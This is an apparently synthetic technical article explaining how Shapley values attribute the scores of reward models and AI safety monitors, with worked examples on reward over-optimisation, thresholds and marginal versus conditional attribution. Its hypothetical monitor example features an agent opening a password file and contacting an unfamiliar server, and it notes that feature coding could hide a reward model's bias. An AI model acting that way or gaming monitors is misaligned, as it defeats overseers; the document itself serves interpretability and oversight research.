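# Shapley value explanations of reward models and safety monitors: marginal and conditional attribution

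## Reward models, safety monitors and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain predictions by treating the parts of an input as the participants and the model's output as the result. Each part's share is called its attribution. AI developers rely heavily on reward models and safety monitors, both of which reduce a long input to a single number without giving reasons. A reward model grades a language model's answers, mostly so that training can push the language model towards answers with higher grades. A safety monitor grades texts, actions or internal activity for harm or misbehaviour, so that someone can block or inspect the worst cases.

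### How a reward model gets its scores

The training data for a reward model consists of comparisons, in which a labeler sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The labeler is usually a person or a carefully prompted language model, and some datasets mix the two, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Developers could instead collect ratings on an absolute scale, but pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit statistical models of choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

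The reward model is a language model with a changed final layer. It outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, instead of a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the standard recipe, developers take that number from the position of the response's last token and discard the outputs at every earlier position. The output therefore doesn't show how the score changed over the response or which sentences affected it.

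Training needs a link between scores and comparisons. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for this kind of data. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the preferred response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

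If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training makes the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is about 1.31 when the rejected response leads by 1, about 0.693 when the scores are equal, and approaches zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. *OR Else* (2026) gives a small example, in which a trainable head of about a million parameters is added to an unchanged one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on 8,000 preference pairs.

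The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability the same, so the zero point cannot be determined from the data. A score of 3.5 is meaningful only relative to another score, such as 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, and recommends testing it on unseen pairs and checking its calibration and downstream results, rather than taking its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

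*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a much larger case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, which was a quick way to gather comparisons because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model had six billion parameters. Labelers who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which gives some indication of how accurately a reward model can predict their preferences. The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6%. Because the zero point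 of the reward scale was arbitrary, the researchers shifted it so that answers written by labelers scored 0 on average.

The finished reward model then trains a language model. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in OpenAI's case) makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. The quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and responses,

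$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the earlier version, trained only to imitate written demonstrations. The subtracted term is a penalty that grows as the model makes its own responses much more probable than the earlier version did, and $\beta$ sets its weight. OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the language model learns to raise its score in ways that no labeler would have endorsed. This was a risk because this stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model replaced the labelers, so anything it had wrongly learned to score highly became part of the training signal.

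### Guard classifiers, probes and judges

Safety monitors come in three main designs. One is the guard classifier, a separate model, often a fine-tuned language model, whose only input is the text of a prompt or a response. It outputs the probability that the text is harmful, sometimes with a category such as weapons or self-harm.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, $h$, as input. The simplest version computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where developers have fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples of harmful and harmless activity. Running a probe adds little computation because the monitored model has already computed $h$.

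A language model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions, for instance to read the record of an AI agent's actions and rate from 0 to 10 how suspicious they look. It needs no extra training, but each record requires a full run of a large model, and the rating can change with the wording of the instructions.

Every monitor design needs a threshold above which the score raises a flag. Harmless cases above the threshold are false alarms, and harmful cases below it are misses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. When harm is rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one transcript in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags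 are false alarms. A reviewer who has to sort them would want to know which part of each transcript triggered the flag.

A reviewer also wants to know whether the monitor responded to the right features of the input. Models tend to learn shortcuts, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes as unintended strategies that fail on new data. A guard classifier that relies on the word "bomb" will flag a history lesson about the Blitz and miss a request for a detonator that doesn't use the word.

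The standard worry about reward models is that they learn to reward length itself. Fuller answers are often better, so labelers often choose the longer one, and a model trained on their choices can learn to favor length regardless of quality. The labels themselves can also be wrong. Labelers work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and they may reward confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. A reward model that reproduces such judgments has learned its data correctly but will still reward the wrong qualities. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same labelers will not expose the problem, because they judged those pairs the same way, but dividing the score among the parts of the answer might.

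### Players, coalitions and shares

The Shapley value needs two ingredients. There is a set $N$ of $n$ players, and there is a value function $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players. Game theorists call such a subset a coalition. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If the profit is known for every possible combination of employees, how should the company split the profit of a day on which everyone came? (In reinforcement learning "value function" means a prediction of future reward, which is something else entirely.)

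Lloyd Shapley's answer, published in 1953, was to look at what each player adds. Let the players arrive one at a time and credit each with the change in $v$ at the moment of arrival. The credit depends on who is already there, so take the average over all orders of arrival. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, he described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. As a formula, player $i$ receives

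$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those who arrive after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders in total.

Averages over orders are one scheme among many, and the case for this one rests on four properties:

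- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the full result minus the result with nobody present.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's share in the sum is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

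No other rule satisfies all four axioms. Sobolev's *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry, *Shapley value*, gives the 1953 version with only three, because its efficiency axiom also covers the null player. That axiom requires that whenever a group $T$ alone determines the result, so that $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$, the shares inside $T$ add up to $v(T)$. If player $i$ never adds anything, then the whole set $N$ and $N$ without $i$ are both such groups. Their shares must add up to the same total, so $i$ gets nothing.

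Shapley values suit reward models in two ways. They depend only on differences in $v$, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, and it doesn't matter that the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. They are also linear, so a developer who averages the scores of two reward models can average the attributions too. But the four properties apply to a game, where $v$ takes a set of players as input, while a reward model takes a text. Someone has to construct $v$ from the model before applying the formula, and the four properties don't specify how.

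### SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this construction popular under the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They were not the first to apply Shapley's formula to predictions, and they said so. Their contribution was to show that several existing methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a sum

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i$$

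in which $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked for three things. The sum must match the model's output on the full input, and a part that was missing from the input to begin with must receive zero. The third requirement is consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that part's number must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three requirements once it is settled how a pattern of zeros and ones becomes an input for the model.

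Lundberg and Lee's framework includes LIME, which switches off different parts of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME's designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so the coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the two agree, which allows a weighted regression to compute Shapley values.

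*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP and LIME to spread a reward model's single score over the tokens of a prompt and its completion, treating each token as a feature that can be switched on or off.

### A three-sentence answer

Whole sentences make a smaller example, with few enough coalitions to do by hand. A user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in Denver, and a language model replies:

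- A: "Water boils at a lower temperature in Denver than at sea level."
- B: "This is because the air pressure there is lower."
- C: "Hope that helps!"

Three players form eight coalitions. Suppose the reward model's scores for them are these:

| Sentences present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 2.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 3.5 |

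The sentences can arrive in six orders. Each row below lists what each sentence adds on arrival.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shares are 2.5 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. They add up to 3.5, the score of the whole answer, as the efficiency property requires.

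B and C have equal shares for different reasons. C, the closing pleasantry, adds half a point in every row, regardless of which other sentences are present, and a developer might ask why it adds anything. B adds a full point in the three orders where A comes before it and nothing in the other three. Its entire share comes from its interaction with A. Separately, A and B score 2 and 0, but together they score 3, which is 1 more than the sum. Shapley's rule splits that extra point equally, so A receives its own 2 plus half a point, and B receives the other half.

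Simpler rules miscount the extra point. Scoring each sentence alone gives 2, 0 and 0.5, which add up to one less than the total because A and B never appear together. Deleting each sentence in turn from the full answer lowers the score by 3, 1 and 0.5, which add up to one more than the total because the interaction is counted twice, once when A is deleted and once when B is.

Regression gives the same shares. With three players, Lundberg and Lee's weights are equal for the six coalitions that contain some but not all of the players. The best-fitting sum that matches the scores for no players and for all three has coefficients 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5. It fits only moderately well, predicting 2.5 for A alone, where the reward model gave 2, and 0.5 for B alone, where the reward model gave 0. It is also half a point too high for A with C and for B with C. A sum of three separate coefficients cannot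 reproduce an interaction, so anyone who looks only at the shares will not learn that B depends on A.

So far we have taken the eight scores as given. But a reward model scores a text, so someone has to decide which text represents "B alone". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Koo and colleagues likewise need a function that turns each pattern of present and absent tokens back into valid text, and there are many candidates.

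To score B alone, one could delete A and C, but the answer would then open with "This is because", with nothing for "This" to refer to. One could instead fill the gaps with sentences from unrelated answers (roughly the marginal rule) or with sentences that would plausibly appear next to B (the conditional rule). A plausible neighbour for B is a sentence much like A, so under the conditional rule the score for B alone might be well above zero. If it were 1.5 and the other seven scores stayed the same, B's share would double to 1, A's would drop to 2.25 and C's to 0.25, even though the answer and its total score had not changed. Readers therefore need to know what text the reward model received when a sentence was absent.

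## Choosing what to explain: the score, the units and the comparison

Computing Shapley values requires choosing which score to divide, which units to divide it among, and which case to compare it with, as well as how to fill in a missing sentence. Two analysts who choose differently can explain the same model output differently without either making a mistake.

### Why a prompt word's share of the reward is arbitrary

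A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Take any reward model $r(x,y)$ and build a second one, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt alone. For two responses to one prompt,

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + c(x) - r(x,y^-) - c(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this gap, so both models predict every preference equally well and have the same training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a formal proposition.

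The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the case of adding one constant to every score, which does not change Shapley values, as the previous section noted. Adding a function $c$ of the prompt can change them if the prompt's words are players, because removing words from the prompt changes $c$. For the second model, the value of a coalition $S$ is $v(S) + c(x_S)$, where $x_S$ is the prompt with only the words in $S$. By linearity, each prompt word's Shapley value is its old value plus its Shapley value for $c$. Since $c$ can be any function, the added amount can be any number, so preference data cannot determine the Shapley values of prompt words.

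Suppose the prompt is "Briefly explain how vaccines work" and "briefly" is the only player. Its Shapley value is then the change in score when it is present. Model 2 is the same as Model 1 except that it adds 10 to the score whenever the prompt contains "briefly".

| | Short answer | Long answer | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, with "briefly" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 1, without it | 3 | 4 | -1 |
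| Share of "briefly" in Model 1 | 2 | -1 | 3 |
| Model 2, with "briefly" | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Model 2, without it | 3 | 4 | -1 |
| Share of "briefly" in Model 2 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Both models give the short answer an 88% chance of winning when "briefly" is present and 27% when it isn't. But the word counts against the long answer in Model 1 and strongly in its favor in Model 2. The Shapley values describe each network correctly, but they include a quantity that came from the network's starting weights and the details of its training, and that no labeler's choice could have corrected.

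OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward so that labelers' answers had an average reward of zero, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it subtracts the same number for every prompt and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve it either, since adding $c(x)$ changes the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount and so leaves the best policy unchanged. Training on absolute ratings would solve the problem.

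The difference between the two responses' scores, shown in the last column of the table, is a better target. In this difference, $c$ cancels for every coalition, provided that each coalition uses the same altered prompt for both responses. The share of "briefly" is then 3 in both models, which means that the word moves the preference by 3 towards the short answer. The difference also equals the log-odds that the reward model assigns to the first response winning. Explaining it doesn't require a new algorithm, because a developer can explain each response separately and subtract the shares. Chen and Guo (2026) point out in *Shapley in Context* that this follows from linearity, which makes the shares of a difference between two outputs equal to the difference between their shares.

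To explain a single response, one can keep the whole prompt in every coalition and let only parts of the response be players, which makes $c(x)$ a constant again. It is less safe to keep the prompt's words as players and ignore their shares. Under the conditional rule, a response word such as "simmer" makes a cooking question more likely. This changes the prompt words that fill the gaps, so part of $c$ ends up in the share of "simmer".

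The difference between two answers' scores depends on which alternative is chosen for comparison. An answer may outscore a rude alternative because it is more polite, and a polite one because it is more accurate, so explaining one difference tells us little about the other. This is a limitation, but the reward model's training data consisted of such pairwise comparisons.

### Probability, log-odds or flag

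If a monitor outputs a probability $p$, we can explain $p$ itself, the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or the yes/no flag set by comparing $p$ with a threshold. These never rank two transcripts in opposite orders, because the log-odds and the flag never decrease as $p$ increases, but they can give the input features very different Shapley values.

A hypothetical monitor for AI agents has two inputs. The first, $a$, is 1 if the agent opened a file of passwords, and the second, $b$, is 1 if it contacted an unfamiliar server. The monitor's log-odds of misbehaviour are $-5 + 6a + 3b$. In the transcript to explain, the agent did both.

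| Present | Log-odds | Probability | Flag at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | -5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| $a$ only | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| $b$ only | -2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| Share of $a$ | 6 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Share of $b$ | 3 | 0.18 | 0 |

In log-odds, the password file counts for twice as much as the server. In probability, it counts for more than four times as much, because the curve from log-odds to probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The server raises the probability by 0.11 when it is added first and by 0.25 when it is added second, an average of 0.18. The curve creates this interaction between the two inputs, which the model itself does not contain.

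The flag's shares also depend on the threshold. At 50%, opening the password file is enough alone and receives all the credit. If the operator raises the threshold to 75%, neither event is enough alone and each receives half, although the monitor, the transcript and the decision are unchanged. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives the same kind of jump for a fixed threshold, where two almost identical inputs on either side of it can have very different shares.

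They also found that log-odds and probability shares can differ in sign. In their model, which has two independent, normally distributed features, a feature at its average value receives a share of zero in log-odds but can receive a positive share in probability. With a starting point of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas for a probit model (which uses the normal curve in place of the sigmoid) give the two average features probability shares of about 0.135 and 0.048. Before the features are known, the model's average probability is about 0.66, because low scores are still possible. Once they are known to be average, it is 0.84. Part of a feature's probability share can therefore come from removing uncertainty about its value. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the ranking of important features also changes in practice when log-odds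 explanations are converted into probabilities.

Log-odds are usually the best choice for finding out what a monitor has learned. A probe computes them as $w \cdot h + b$ before applying the sigmoid, so its score splits into one term per activation with no spurious interactions. Log-odds also avoid saturation. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a hospital note with two warning signs, where removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. However, log-odds give equal changes equal credit, even where the probability barely moves. A phrase that raises the log-odds from -9 to -5 receives 4 points for raising the probability from about 0.0001 to 0.007, a change no reviewer would care about.

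Explaining the probability makes more sense when it is well calibrated and someone uses it as a probability, for example to estimate how many harmful transcripts are in a batch. When a user complains about a blocked request, the flag's shares explain the block most directly. But they should come with the threshold, and with a warning if the score was close to it.

Even "log-odds" can be ambiguous when several replacements fill a gap, because the analyst can average their log-odds, or average their probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a case where the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

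One could also learn the scale from the data. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) argues that ordinary Shapley values can have badly distorted ranks and signs when contributions don't add up on the scale of the payoff, and proposes a regression that learns a transformation of the payoff along with the shares. This could recover log-odds if only the probabilities were available. But the shares would then be in units of the learned scale, and a reviewer would still have to work out what they mean for the flag.

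For a monitor with several categories, the explanation can cover one category's score or the difference between two. Explaining the score for "weapons" shows why it was high, while explaining "weapons" minus "self-harm" shows why the monitor chose one label over the other. For a judge that rates suspicion from 0 to 10, the explanation can cover the expected rating if the probabilities of the possible ratings are available. Chen and Guo do something similar with FinBERT, a language model that classifies the tone of financial text. They score positive as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as -1, and explain the average weighted by FinBERT's probabilities.

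### What counts as a part

Tokens are the obvious players because a language model reads text as tokens, but a single token often means nothing. Koo and colleagues illustrate their method with the text "I like apples", where the reward model has to score "like" alone for one of the coalitions. Sentences are easier to read and there are fewer of them, but a sentence's share of the score doesn't show which word mattered. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), which also divides a reward model's score among pieces of text, treats the segmentation as a setting that trades detail against computation. The choice of units also affects what the attributions mean, because the same words can receive a different total when the text is divided differently.

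The Shapley value divides a joint effect equally among the players that are all needed to produce it, so a word can gain credit just by being split into more pieces. Suppose a monitor's log-odds rise by 6 only if the words "delete", "audit" and "log" all appear. If each word is a player, each receives 2 points, and "audit log" has 4 in total. If the analyst treats "audit log" as one player, it and "delete" receive 3 each, so the phrase loses a point. If the players are tokens and the tokenizer splits "delete" in two, each of the four tokens receives 1.5, which gives "delete" and "audit log" 3 points each.

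Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove a formula that explains this. Any pattern of scores over coalitions can be written as a sum of effects, each belonging to a particular set of players, and a player's Shapley value is the total of its equal parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Here $I(T)$ is the effect that belongs to the set $T$. Some effects need every member of the set present and others need only one, but both kinds divide equally among the members. If $k$ players inside a group and $m$ players outside it share an effect, the group's members receive $k/(k+m)$ of it in total as separate players, but $1/(1+m)$ when merged into one player. These fractions are equal if $k = 1$ or $m = 0$, so merging changes a group's total only through effects that involve at least two of its members and at least one outsider.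 Those changes can also cancel out.

The pasta answer from the previous section has no such effect. Merging sentences A and B gives a player with a share of 3, which is the sum of their separate shares, 2.5 and 0.5. The extra point from having both sentences stays inside the group. Merging B and C also leaves their total share unchanged, since only B contributes to that extra point.

Zheng and colleagues define a group's share differently from simple merging, counting only the effects that involve all its members and excluding those that involve only some. The proportion that involves all the members measures whether the model treats the group as a unit. In neural networks that they trained on functions with known interactions, the measure averaged 0.948 for groups that always acted as units and 0.013 for groups that never did. They also tested it on film reviews, using the language model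 BERT-large fine-tuned to classify sentiment. "Mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425. Two phrases are weak evidence about language in general, but a developer could use the same measure to decide whether to treat "audit log" as one player.

Measured properties such as an answer's length, number of bullet points or politeness are closer to the questions that developers ask. A reward model reads text, not a table of properties, so the developer has to fit a second model that predicts the score from the properties, or edit the text to change one property at a time. How each property is coded then affects the result. In one example from *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), age was a model's most important feature when coded as a number, with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers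 sorted ages into bins, its weight fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. Merging two racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero. The researchers warn that someone could deliberately choose a coding that makes a model look less dependent on a sensitive feature. A developer who wanted to hide a reward model's preference for long answers could try this by coding length as "short" or "long".

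Some properties also determine one another. Sudjianto and Burakov, who study credit scoring, put an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilization into a single block because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of them would describe an applicant who can't exist. Word count, number of sentences and average sentence length belong together for the same reason. When two fields are duplicates, such as two records of the same missed payment, Sudjianto and Burakov's conditional version of the Shapley value splits the attribution equally between them. An analyst who lists both word count and character count may therefore conclude that neither matters much, when length as a whole matters a great deal.

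Internal features represent what the model computed rather than the text it was given. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a sparse autoencoder to convert activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained probes on these features to recognise positive and negative film reviews, and explained the probes' log-odds with Shapley values. Then they increased features one at a time and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

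Features with larger Shapley values tended to have larger effects, but only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The Shapley values showed no reliable relationship with the direction of the effects. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to steer a model with them, but the Shapley values divided the probe's score, while the test recorded the language model's own predictions. A monitor's developer may care only about the probe, in which case GPT-2's next word is the wrong output to test. The linear probe's weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. This is less surprising given that a weight describes what happens when a feature increases, whereas a Shapley value reflects how the feature's present value differs from a reference.

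### Compared with what?

Shapley values account only for the difference between the scores of the full input and the empty input. In the pasta example the empty answer scored 0, which was convenient but unrealistic. If the reward model had given it -2 and the other seven scores had stayed the same, the shares would have added up to 5.5, and each sentence's share would have been two-thirds of a point higher. An empty answer rarely appears in preference data, so there is little reason to trust the score a reward model gives it.

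The password monitor starts at log-odds of -5, and its shares of 6 and 3 account for the rise to 4. They don't explain the -5, which might reflect how rare misbehaviour was in the training data, so reports of Shapley values should include the starting score. Another advantage of explaining the difference between two responses' scores is that the starting difference is exactly zero if the prompt stays fixed and both responses are reduced to the same empty text. The shares then add up to the whole difference.

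The reference can be another sentence. Chen and Guo explained a sentence about strong earnings for the quarter, which FinBERT scored at 0.94, by comparing it with "The company reported financial statement for this year", which scored -0.04. "Strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" -0.02, for a total of 0.98, the difference between the two scores. The comparison is easy to understand because the reference is nearly neutral and close to ordinary English. But "The company reported" opens both sentences, so its share had to be zero, and a zero share may therefore mean only that the reference already contained the part.

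The choice of comparison can change the apparent cause of a flag. Suppose the monitored agent is a system administrator's assistant that opens the password file every day. If we compare the flagged transcript with the assistant's ordinary ones, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the password file receives a share of 0 and the server receives all 3 points of log-odds. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Each variable receives one half when the comparison point is $(0,0)$, but the second variable receives the full value of 1 when it is $(1,0)$.

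In a purely additive model, changing the reference shifts a feature's share by the same amount for every input, so the differences between inputs stay the same. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a closely related result for naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up one piece of evidence per feature. It shows that the classifier's log-odds contributions and its Shapley values differ only by a fixed shift. When features interact, changing the reference no longer shifts a feature's share equally for every input. In the product $x_1 x_2$, for example, the effect of changing one variable depends on the other.

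Sudjianto and Burakov show how much the comparison group can change an explanation, using a simulated loan applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the largest reason for the low score. High credit use became the largest reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. US rules on explaining credit refusals allow comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

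People who run safety monitors face a similar choice. Comparing a flagged transcript with all harmless traffic may mostly show that it involved computer security. Comparing it with harmless transcripts from the same kind of task is more likely to show what was unusual about it, so this is usually the better comparison for a reviewer deciding whether to act. With a group of reference transcripts, the analyst still has to decide which ones can supply replacements for the removed parts, alongside the parts that are kept.

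## Two ways to treat an absent feature: marginal and conditional

The marginal rule fills in an absent feature without regard to the rest of the input, while the conditional rule takes the rest into account. The choice matters when features tend to occur together, as length and bullet points do in chatbot answers, because it can determine which of them gets the credit for a score.

### Three value functions

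Let $x$ be the input to explain and $f(x)$ its score. Write $x_S$ for the features in coalition $S$ and $x_{\bar S}$ for the absent ones. Let $X$ be a random example from the background distribution, which is the collection that supplies replacements. The three usual value functions are

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

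The baseline rule keeps $x_S$ and replaces every absent feature with the same fixed content $b$, so its value is the model's score for that single altered input.

The marginal rule replaces each absent feature with the corresponding feature of a random example. The value it assigns to $S$ is the average score when we fix the features in $S$ and let the others vary as they do across the whole dataset. Papers also call this rule interventional or off-manifold.

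The conditional rule averages the score over only those examples that match the input on the features in $S$. Its value is the expected score given only $x_S$. Papers also call this rule observational or on-manifold.

Suppose a response has 400 words and 12 bullet points, and the bullet count is present but the length is absent. The baseline rule might set the length to zero words. The marginal rule would use the lengths of all responses in the collection, including one-line replies that could not hold 12 bullet points. The conditional rule would use only the lengths of responses with 12 bullet points.

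All three rules give $f(x)$ when every feature is present. When every feature is absent, the marginal and conditional rules both give the average score over the collection. Their shares therefore add up to the same total, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and the two rules differ only in how they divide it among the features. Under the baseline rule, the total is $f(x) - f(b)$.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats the marginal rule as a baseline rule with a random baseline. By linearity, an analyst can compute baseline shares against each example in the collection and average them to get the marginal shares. All the replacements in one altered input should come from the same example. Suppose two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average score is 0.5 if both values come from one example,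 but 0.25 if the analyst draws each value separately.

### Why the rules agree when features are independent

Suppose the features are independent of one another. Knowing $x_S$ then tells us nothing about the absent features, so $p(u \mid x_S) = p(u)$ for any values $u$ that they might take. For every coalition $S$,

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \int f(x_S, u)\, p(u \mid x_S)\, du = \int f(x_S, u)\, p(u)\, du = v_{\text{marg}}(S)$$

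When features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions are the same, so the Shapley values are too. This holds for any model. The two rules can therefore give different Shapley values only when features are dependent.

In a linear model, correlation between features can change their conditional shares but not their marginal ones. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, then under the marginal rule, adding feature $i$ to any coalition replaces its average $\mu_i$ with its actual value, so its share is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ whatever the correlations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, uses the example $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, where every feature has an average of 0. With independent features, both rules give shares of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8 and a joint normal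 distribution, the marginal shares do not change, but the conditional shares become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because correlation moves the conditional shares of related features closer together.

### A reward model that scores only length

Suppose a developer describes each response by its length, $x_1$, and its number of bullet points, $x_2$. The reward model's score is the length, so $f = x_1$. Both features are standardised, so 0 is average and 2 is two standard deviations above average. Longer responses tend to have more bullet points, and the two features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The developer wants to explain the score of a response at $(2,2)$, which is long and has many bullet points.

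The conditional rule uses the average length of responses with a given number of bullet points. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the general formula for normal features, which here reduces to $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = 0.8\,x_2$. A response with $x_2 = 2$ has an expected length of 1.6.

| Present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
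|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| length only | 2 | 2 |
| bullet points only | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| **Share of length** | 2 | 1.2 |
| **Share of bullet points** | 0 | 0.8 |

The two columns of values differ only in the row for bullet points alone. Under the marginal rule, the length stays at its average, so the score is 0. Under the conditional rule, bullet points suggest a long response, so the score is 1.6. Bullet points therefore add 1.6 when they are added first and nothing when they are added second, for an average of 0.8. Length adds 2 when it is added first and 0.4 when it is added second, for an average of 1.2.

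If a writer removes the bullet points by running the items together into paragraphs of the same total length, the score stays at 2, as the marginal share of zero implied. Anyone who had read the conditional share as the effect of removing the bullet points would have expected the score to drop to 1.2. If the writer instead deletes the items and the length falls to 0.5, the score also falls to 0.5. This is consistent with the marginal shares, because the writer has changed both features and the change in length caused the whole drop.

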